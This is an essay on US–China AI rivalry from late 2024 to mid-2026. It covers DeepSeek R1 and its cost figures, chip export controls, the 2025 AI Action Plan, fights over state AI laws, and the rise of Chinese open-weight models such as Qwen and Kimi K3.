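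On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a much more modest project that he nonetheless called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He described the country as being "in a race for global technology dominance". He directed the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, to connect the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform. Researchers would use it to train AI models for science and speed up work in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and new materials.

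A year after the USCC's report, the government had adopted its comparison to the Manhattan Project but not its proposal for a program to build AGI. The Genesis Mission was meant to use AI for science. It did not merge the private laboratories or move their researchers to a secret site, and Congress would have to provide any new money separately.

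## January 2025: DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

When the USCC urged Congress in November 2024 to race China to AGI, critics asked for evidence that China was competing. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming, and let anyone download it for free. Many Americans took R1 as the evidence critics had asked for. A week after the release, the American chip company Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any company ever had.

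### Nine days in January

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of President Trump's second inauguration, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Supporters of the revocation soon connected it to R1's release, though the two were unrelated.

On 21 January Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America must win the AI war". *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him as saying, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal." In the letter behind the advertisement, which Scale AI published, Wang wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were. He also wrote, without giving a source, that China's government outspent Washington about ten to one on putting AI to use. He did not mention DeepSeek, and he had probably planned the advertisement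 before R1 came out.

Wang said Washington spent about 90 percent of its AI money on algorithms. He proposed spending 60 percent on compute, 30 percent on data and 10 percent on algorithms, as the big technology companies do. His company, Scale AI, labels and produces training data, so he was asking the government to buy much more of what he sold. Albergotti thought it would be a huge mistake to dismiss such ideas as self-interested hype. The ratio may well suit a company that builds frontier models, but it suits a government less well because companies have little reason to fund basic research that their rivals can use.

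Also on 21 January, Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Days later Meta raised its planned capital spending to $65 billion.

On Sunday the 26th, Marc Andreessen wrote on X, "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." Steidler quotes the post in full in *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*. Kai-Fu Lee had already used "Sputnik moment" to describe AlphaGo's effect on China. By Monday, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

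Investors sold technology shares on Monday, 27 January. Nvidia fell 17 percent and lost $593 billion in value, more than double the previous one-day record, also set by Nvidia, in September, according to StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption*. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could build a model this good with so few chips, other companies would buy fewer too. DeepSeek had published its cost figure a month earlier, so what had changed by that Monday was mostly how many people had noticed it.

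Trump spoke to House Republicans the same day, and headlines quoted his remark that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries". According to the official text in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, he also used the word "positive" four times, because he expected American companies to get the same results for less money. He added that nobody really knew whether the reports were true.

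Chuck Schumer, by then the Senate's minority leader, was more alarmed. In his main speech, on 28 January (Congressional Record, 2025), he said, "If America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". He called AGI the ultimate goal and said R1 was nothing compared with what would happen if China reached it first. He also said the chatbot had topped Apple's chart within hours of DeepSeek's announcement. It had taken about a week, and he seems to have mistaken the day of the market crash for the day of the release.

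### How DeepSeek made R1

Like o1, R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had not published its method for o1, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described how DeepSeek made R1.

DeepSeek's researchers began with V3, a general model they had released in December. They gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, had it write 16 answers to each, and trained it to favour the answers that scored above the group's average. They used no human examples of reasoning at first. The model's score on an American mathematics competition for school pupils rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers grew longer as it went back more often to check its own steps. The answers from this early version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the researchers added several thousand readable examples and further training to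 produce R1.

DeepSeek released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell the model, but it did not release the training data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation and that R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done. He suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 had hidden.

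### Where $5.6 million came from

Most reports that DeepSeek had matched American models for about $6 million go back to a short calculation in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek multiplied the hours its Nvidia H800 chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. It published the figures for R1 later.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
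| V3: training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 in total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1: further training on top of V3 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

DeepSeek stated that the V3 figure excluded earlier research and test runs. A calculation of this kind also leaves out:

- the price of the chips (Amodei put 50,000 chips of the same generation at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, which would make the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3 worth about $41 million)
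- salaries and the cost of collecting data
- apparently, the earlier reasoning model that DeepSeek used to teach V3
- the cost of running the chatbot for its users

The reported number of GPU hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to a model with V3's design and estimated about 2.5 million hours. V3 was also unusually efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar or lower quality, took 30.84 million hours on better chips.

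It was a mistake to compare the cost of one training run with everything American companies spend on AI. Trump, for example, contrasted DeepSeek's method with spending "billions and billions". Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered better than V3, for a few tens of millions of dollars. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given quality falls about fourfold every year. On that assumption, one should expect roughly what DeepSeek achieved, which was a somewhat weaker model trained most of a year later for about an eighth of the money. Amodei runs a competitor and gave no exact figure for Claude, but his rate is close to Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms alone reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year.

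What was new, he thought, was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected savings.

### Tighter chip controls or looser ones

Amodei had called for stronger chip controls a few weeks earlier, and he argued that DeepSeek made them more important. When training gets cheaper, he wrote, companies spend the same amount or more to build a better model. He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that American companies would have those chips, and that if China could not get them, the United States and its allies would lead at least for a time. They might then keep that lead, because AI can help to build better AI.

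Brookings drew the opposite lesson the same week in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), which argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to do more with fewer resources, while costing American companies sales.

DeepSeek's own report partly supports Brookings. Because of the H800's slower connections, DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of work into keeping the chips busy while data moved between them. Their other main ways of saving computation, such as using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token, would have appealed to any company. DeepSeek seems unlikely to have done worse with more and faster chips. Its chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

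R1 is a poor test of the controls because Washington had let Nvidia sell the H800 to China until October 2023. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, a mix of H800s, H20s that were still legal to sell to China, and H100s that must have been smuggled. Nvidia, however, said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls. Amodei thought the mix showed that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only H100s. He also thought smugglers could hide tens of thousands of chips but not millions.

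Later evidence mostly supports him on the shortage. A year after R1, DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) reported that the United States was far ahead in building data centres, and that a leading Huawei chip had reached 60 percent of the H100's performance in running models but was much weaker for training them. It's less clear whether the shortage will give the United States a lasting lead, and this became harder to judge in December 2025, when Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200.

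### "DeepSeek Unmasked"

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which it summarised in four findings. The committee said DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that Washington lists as a Chinese military company, and altered its answers to suit the Communist Party, as Chinese law requires. It also said DeepSeek was "highly likely" to have unlawfully distilled American models, and appeared to use Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that Washington does not allow China to buy.

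The finding on censorship is well supported, because Chinese law openly requires censorship. The committee was less sure about distillation and chips, but its publicity left out much of that uncertainty. The announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), presented the use of unlawfully obtained material as something the report had revealed. The committee's newsletter, *The Select* (2025), stated as fact that shell companies and other middlemen had supplied DeepSeek with restricted chips. If DeepSeek did distil American models, its cost figure is less impressive than it looks, since American companies had paid for part of the work.

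The committee wanted Washington to expand export controls, enforce them better and prepare for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. That same week, the Commerce Department restricted sales of more chips to China, including the H20, which Amodei had already wanted to ban in January.

### Fewer rules and more data centres

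David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, used R1 to defend revoking Biden's order. He said the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer. R1 was decent evidence that the contest was close, but not that the order had slowed anyone down. The order's main demand on the largest developers was to report their safety tests. o1 came out while the order was in force, and DeepSeek built R1 in China, which already had three sets of binding rules on AI.

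Technology companies concluded that they should build more. *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed to the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource overall when they can use it more efficiently. Government officials reasoned similarly. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, found that officials responded to the cheap Chinese model by calling for more energy and faster construction, while Chinese state media celebrated it as proof that the American blockade had failed.

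Nadella was right about demand. The big American technology companies have kept raising their spending, and the investors who sold Nvidia because they expected AI to need fewer chips were wrong. But the companies would probably also have decided to spend more if the Chinese model had been expensive, and they could have cited it as proof that China was outspending them. R1 did not start the building boom either, since Trump had announced Stargate, the OpenAI and SoftBank project, almost a week before the market fell.

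### How much R1 resembled Sputnik

DeepSeek most resembled Sputnik in how it surprised Americans. The Soviet Union had said publicly that it would launch a satellite, and DeepSeek had published V3 and its cost in December, but most Americans noticed only afterwards. Adam Thierer, who studies technology policy at the free-market think tank R Street, told Congress in 2025 that he was "as stunned as all of you", ten months after testifying that America was lucky not to have to worry about such a shock.

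Thierer also said that China had caught up, which went further than the evidence. Amodei estimated that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. R1 came out four months after o1. Schumer's wording, that China "is catching up", was more accurate. The best Chinese models are still some months behind.

DeepSeek was much less secretive than the Soviet government had been about Sputnik. The Soviet government concealed the rocket's design and even the name of its chief designer. DeepSeek released its model for free and explained how it had trained it, so American companies could copy the useful parts within weeks. It disclosed less about its data and chips.

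Sputnik was also a state project, while DeepSeek was a private company that had grown out of a Chinese hedge fund. Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, thought this made R1 in some ways the bigger event, because few people in 1957 believed that the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one. His point is a good one if R1 reflected the abilities of Chinese companies in general, as the strong Chinese models that followed suggest. But the same point weakens the case for reading R1 as a move by Beijing. None of the House committee's four findings was that the Chinese government had directed R1's development.

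Sputnik frightened Americans largely because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. R1 had no comparable military significance. The House committee said that Chinese military research institutes had used DeepSeek's tools to write code and foreign-language text, but these are common office uses of chatbots. The committee also mentioned models with possible uses in cyber warfare and surveillance, which are a more serious concern but not one comparable to a new missile.

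The government's response was much smaller too. Within a year of Sputnik, Congress had created NASA and passed a law to fund the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. In 2025, Schumer asked for legislation and investment, but Congress passed nothing on that scale, and most of the new money came from companies. The night before his speech, the Trump administration had ordered a halt to most federal grants, including those for university research. It withdrew the order two days later. Schumer spent far more of his speech on the halt than on DeepSeek.

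## 2025: The AI Action Plan and the meaning of "winning"

Two weeks after DeepSeek's R1 drove down Nvidia's shares, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he said that building power plants and chip factories, not "hand-wringing about safety," would win the AI future. He promised that American AI would remain "the gold standard" and that the United States would be the partner of choice for countries adopting AI.

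Vance warned his audience against buying cheap cameras and 5G equipment from "authoritarian regimes". He plainly meant China, but he was talking more about who buys its technology than about its laboratories. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States did not join the more than 60 nations, including China, that signed the summit's joint statement on AI.

### What the companies asked for

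The Trump administration had invited ideas for an AI Action Plan, and in April the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted the United States to win, but they meant different things by winning.

OpenAI (2025) named China, its government or its Communist Party more than 30 times in 15 pages. OpenAI wanted the United States to be "winning diffusion", meaning that as much of the world as possible would build on American AI. It used a business term, "total addressable market", for every country except China and its few allies. Biden's worldwide chip rule had sorted countries into three tiers. OpenAI proposed keeping the tiers but moving many more countries into the top one and ending the caps on how much computing power countries could buy, while still shutting China out.

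OpenAI also connected its domestic requests to China. It counted 781 AI bills in the state legislatures and argued that such laws helped China because they were easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. It also wanted the government to protect its right to train models on copyrighted works. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use everything and American developers could not.

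Newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI at the time over its unpaid use of their work. The company had also signed licensing deals with several publishers, so if it couldn't use the material for free, it would probably have paid for it rather than gone without. The Action Plan didn't mention copyright, but Trump took OpenAI's side in the speech launching the plan and said China wasn't paying for every article either.

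For Anthropic (2025), winning still mostly meant getting to very capable AI first. The company repeated its chief executive's forecast that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and wanted tighter export controls to widen the American lead before then. It asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and to lower the limit of 1,700 H100s that a buyer in a middle-tier country could order without review. It also wanted to keep the government's AI Safety Institute, and thought developers should have to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security.

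### Senator Cruz's hearing

On 8 May Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, he said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", but he spent much of his opening statement on Europe. He said the American economy was about the same size as Europe's in 1993 and was now more than 50 percent larger, and that technology and shale oil and gas explained nearly all of the difference. He blamed heavy European regulation.

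This is weak evidence about a race with China. Shale has nothing to do with software rules, and China, the rival Cruz was worried about, had regulated AI more than the United States had.

Sam Altman, who had suggested licensing powerful models two years earlier, now said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) noted that the mood in Congress had also moved far in that direction. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the clearest definition of winning when he said the most important factor was "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world".

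The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, largely agreed. She wanted American chips and AI systems to spread quickly so that the United States would not face "another Huawei", a Chinese supplier whose equipment other countries had already installed by the time Washington objected. But she added that export controls "are not a trade strategy" and that presidents should not use them in trade negotiations.

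### The Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan opens by saying the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its three signatories were Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They wrote that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits, and they compared winning in AI to winning the space race.

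The comparison fits poorly because the space race had a clear end point, the Moon landing, while the size of an ecosystem depends on market share, which a country can gain or lose every year. The claim itself is more plausible for chips than for models. Programmers who have written years of software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and each new user gives others more reason to write tools for the same chips. A company that uses an American chatbot in its software can often replace it with a Chinese one in days. The signatories also didn't explain how a large market share brings military benefits, beyond arguing that exports would keep allies from depending on an adversary's technology.

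The AI Action Plan has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. The words "China" and "Chinese" appear only five times in the body of the text, but "adversaries" and "rivals" appear more often. The term "AGI" does not appear, although the USCC had urged Congress to race towards it eight months earlier. Outside its introduction, the plan mentions the AI race only once, in a passage on the electricity grid, and many of its proposals do not rely on the idea of a race.

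| Relation to the race | Examples from the plan |
|---|---|
| Makes sense only with a rival | checking where advanced chips are; controlling parts for chipmaking machines; testing Chinese models for censorship |
| Depends on the claim about the largest ecosystem | selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software; supporting open models |
| Useful anyway, but more urgent in a race | faster permits for data centres; a bigger grid; fewer federal rules; more AI in the military |
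| Little to do with a race | retraining workers; helping courts detect faked evidence; screening orders for synthetic DNA |

The plan was less hostile to safety work than Vance's speech. The White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and called for research on understanding and controlling AI. It also wanted government experts to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and other weapons. It justified this partly by arguing that, because America led in AI, dangers in American models were likely to appear in foreign ones soon.

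Supporters of the Action Plan often mentioned China, which the plan itself had mostly left out. A group representing small technology companies praised Trump for countering "China's growing influence", in a statement collected by the American Presidency Project. The Hill reported that outside observers generally agreed with the administration about how intense the race was and how important it was to win. One of those observers worked at Wedbush Securities, whose clients invest in technology shares.

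### From AGI to market share

Many officials under Biden came to think winning meant reaching AGI before China, or at least staying far ahead at the frontier. By summer 2025, Trump's officials were more likely to mean getting the world to use American chips and models. Rubio said the plan would ensure "that the world continues to run on American technology", according to the White House (2025). The day they published the plan, officials also issued an order promoting exports of the American "AI technology stack", from chips to applications.

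The older meaning survived in the plan, which still called for the United States to have the most powerful AI systems in the world. *The AI Grand Bargain*, by Biden's former AI adviser Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins (2025), begins its case for a bargain between government and the AI industry with the American lead in models' general abilities. But the newer meaning had powerful advocates among companies that sell abroad, such as Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip designers Nvidia and AMD. It also resembles Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 argument that using AI widely would matter more than inventing it.

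The two meanings lead to opposite policies on chips. Officials who want the United States to reach AGI first have a reason to keep advanced chips at home or with close allies, while those who want the world to run on American technology have a reason to sell them. In May, Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" in defending sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, as *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs points out. Biden's officials had cited much the same goal to justify limiting such sales.

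OpenAI and Cantwell wanted to sell American technology to nearly everyone except China. Nvidia wanted to sell to China as well.

### The H20 and the H200

The H20 can perform about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Under the formula in the October 2022 rule, it scores about 2,400, half the original limit of 4,800. But it moves data in and out of its memory faster than the much more powerful H100. This helps it generate answers quickly, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly as the text grows. Anthropic argued that the H20 was therefore also valuable for training reasoning models like R1, which generate huge numbers of answers during training.

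In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell there. In July, nine days before the Action Plan came out, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that Washington wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Cantwell had warned against this kind of bargaining in May.

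On 8 December Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit and nearly seven times as much as the H20. Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for such sales all year. He said that China already had AI and could make its own chips, so the controls mainly protected Huawei from competition. He also said that about half the world's AI researchers were Chinese. If they wrote software for Nvidia's chips, developers elsewhere would probably keep doing so, but if they switched to Huawei's, Huawei could later offer the rest of the world a complete Chinese system. Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had already fallen from 95 to 50 percent, and that the sales would help pay for its research.

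Anthropic thought that a shortage of chips was China's main weakness and that Washington should not relieve it. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of the plan but called strict export controls a crucial next step. The company objected to the H20 decision and expected China to keep developing its own chips whether or not it could buy American ones. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling the H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison was a considerable exaggeration, since the H200 is not a weapon and has many peaceful uses.

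Both companies had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need them.

Beijing's response to the H20 was an early test of Huang's argument, and it went against him. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. Beijing evidently cared more about self-reliance than about the convenience of Nvidia's software. Huang could fairly answer that Beijing learned this priority from years of American controls. But the priority makes the dependence he hoped for hard to restore, and it supports Anthropic's point that sales would not stop China from building its own industry.

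Anthropic's case is weaker where, like the Biden administration's, it depends on powerful AI arriving before China can make enough chips of its own.

### The attempt to bar state AI laws

OpenAI had also asked for relief from state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. He and other supporters argued that companies could not keep up with China while following 50 sets of rules.

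Many Republicans opposed the ban. Seventeen Republican governors wrote that it would take away states' power to protect their citizens. Tennessee protects musicians from imitations of their voices, and one of its senators, Marsha Blackburn, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with exceptions for such laws and for child safety. She then decided it was still too broad. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure, and even Cruz voted to drop it.

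The vote was a defeat for the ban more than for the race narrative. Most Republican critics of the ban also wanted to beat China, but they did not think that goal justified leaving children, musicians and consumers unprotected for years when Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with.

The Action Plan, published three weeks later, was milder. The White House wanted agencies to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective, but said Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". Republican leaders tried in the autumn to add a ban to the annual defence bill and failed again.

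Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of those laws. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband funding. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

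At the signing, Trump said there would be "only one winner" and that companies could not succeed if they needed approval from 50 states, while Chinese companies had a single place to go. Most state laws did not require such approval. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed in September, required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get approval before releasing a model. The comparison also fit poorly with Trump's opposition to regulation, because the regulator Chinese companies go to can keep a chatbot off the market.

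There is a reasonable case for one national standard, since 50 different laws can be expensive to follow, especially for small companies, but that case does not depend on competition with China. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote in March that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson wrote that the government had resisted state initiatives and "punted responsibility to Congress" (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

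### China's two plans

On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump launched his AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang opened an AI conference in Shanghai by warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. China also published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for shared safety rules, open-source software, common technical standards and help for poorer countries to build computing centres and train people.

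Chinese officials were presenting China as the country that shares its AI, much as Vance had presented the United States as the partner of choice. The Chinese plan did not describe AI as a race. But China hoped to put the new organisation's headquarters in Shanghai, and a country that helps others build their AI systems and write their standards is likely to sell them more. American officials worried about this, and the Action Plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

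A month later the State Council issued its AI Plus guidelines, which focused mainly on using AI within China. The council wanted AI agents, smart devices and similar products to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The guidelines covered science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. As with the 2017 targets, officials left it rather unclear what would count toward meeting them.

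AI Plus is good evidence that Beijing's public priority was adoption rather than AGI, but weaker evidence about the priorities of Chinese companies. In September Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's goal was superintelligence, and DeepSeek had long said it was working towards AGI. In the United States, too, laboratories talked about AGI while the government talked about exports and adoption.

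### Kahl's "The Myth of the AI Race"

In January 2026, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, criticised the Action Plan's central idea in *The Myth of the AI Race*, an essay in Foreign Affairs. He objected that the administration was treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. He thought the United States and China were not converging on the same path to leadership, and that neither could achieve true dominance.

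Kahl did not dismiss the rivalry. The previous summer, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation had counted at least five AI races between the two countries. In their account, the countries compete to innovate, to bring AI into their security services, to spread it through their economies while managing the disruption, and to shape the technology other countries use. The fifth is a race to the bottom, which Kahl and Mitre thought both countries should avoid. A country could lead in innovation and lose ground in the other races.

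The events of 2025 mostly support Kahl. Washington and Beijing published different goals, and American officials disagreed about whether selling a chip to China helped the United States win or lose. The American lead also shrank too quickly to be a good basis for lasting dominance. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls.

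But Kahl's argument fails if winning one of the races lets a country win the others. Aschenbrenner and Amodei had both argued that the leader could use AI to build better AI. If so, it could also use its models to design better weapons, factories and robots, and its rival's initial advantage in robots or customers would matter little. This is more plausible now than when Kahl wrote, because AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' own research. A three-month lead would also matter more than it used to, because models now improve more in that time.

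Even then, the leader would need time to turn better models into power plants, chip factories and weapons, and its rival could copy some of the models in the meantime. In a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute, Dan Wang writes that he would rather talk about winning "the AI future" than the AI race. He wants the United States to expand its power supply, revive its manufacturing and help companies and workers use AI, because China might otherwise do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

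## 2023–2026: The contest over open-weight models

By the end of 2025, many American officials thought the AI race would be won by the country whose technology the rest of the world used. China was already ahead on that measure in open-weight models.

A company that uses a closed model such as Claude sends every request to the developer, who can charge for it, watch for misuse or cut the customer off. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer does later. The developer earns little from it directly, but other programmers may come to build on it by default. People comparing the two countries' open models therefore ask who uses them as well as how good they are. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* estimates that Chinese models offer about 90 percent of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost.

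### From Llama to Qwen

At first, Americans worried that their own open-weight models would help China. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its Llama model in February 2023, somebody posted them online about a week later, and in July Meta let most companies use Llama 2 for free. Chinese developers badly needed the help. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that after the chip controls and ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Chinese commentators were asking why such breakthroughs were not happening in China.

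Some evidence supported the worry. In November 2023 programmers noticed that the first model from 01.AI, Kai-Fu Lee's new company, used Llama's design with two parts renamed, although 01.AI had trained it from scratch. A year later Reuters reported that researchers, some from a Chinese military institute, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for intelligence work. Meta prohibited military use but could not enforce the ban on people who had already downloaded the model. The company replied that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI.

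Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that closing American models would mainly hurt the United States and its allies, and would not keep the models from China because spies could steal them anyway. Nobody really tested his argument, because Chinese developers soon stopped needing Llama. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Alibaba's Qwen models passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025 and had almost twice as many by March 2026.

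American companies were by then building on Chinese models. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) cites Airbnb, whose chief executive said its customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen.

### Why Chinese companies give their models away

The shortage of chips is probably the most important reason Chinese developers release open-weight models. A developer that serves its own model needs more chips for every new user. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the Beijing company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Once it published the weights, companies with more chips could serve K3 instead, and seven were soon doing so through a single marketplace. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals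 Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, add that Chinese chipmakers can tune their products for open models.

Openness also attracts people and money. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* points out that the attention DeepSeek received showed other start-ups how to win over investors and recruits. Foreign programmers who get used to Qwen may later rent Alibaba's cloud servers. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) also lists prestige for China and a wish to undercut the American laboratories' revenue among the motives.

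Some of these motives are companies' and others are Beijing's. Alibaba released its first Qwen weights in 2023. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for using a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). As with the 2017 plan, the government seems to have endorsed what companies were already doing.

The companies keep some commercial rights over their models. Under K3's licence, quoted in Willison (2026), a business that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year. Moonshot was reportedly asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of what they would earn from hosting K3.

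### gpt-oss and the ATOM project

Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, in July 2025. Less than two weeks later, the Trump administration argued in its AI Action Plan that open models could become global standards in business and research, and therefore had "geostrategic value." It wanted leading open models founded on American values, but left developers to decide whether to release them. It offered to improve researchers' access to compute but did not propose paying anyone to build a model.

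After DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman said he was excited for the world to build on an open American system based on democratic values, much as he had argued for "democratic AI" a year earlier.

The researcher Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project the same week. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* describes how it grew out of his "American DeepSeek Project". The project declared that America "has lost its lead in open models" and called for several laboratories, each with more than 10,000 advanced chips, to train them. At the time, Lambert worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which builds open models and would have been an obvious candidate for any funding.

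gpt-oss did well. Six months after its release, the larger version had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age. DeepSeek's V3.2 never reached the equivalent mark for its own size. This suggests that developers were not choosing Chinese models out of any preference for them. American companies simply released fewer good ones. Lambert and Brand counted about 56 million downloads for all the newer American entrants together, among them Nvidia and IBM, against 942 million for Qwen.

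### Kimi K3 and the current leaders

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Within a day of the unveiling, it had passed Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, on a leaderboard for building websites. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that it added to a sell-off in technology shares, with the Nasdaq down 1.4 percent that Friday. The market had reacted far more strongly to R1.

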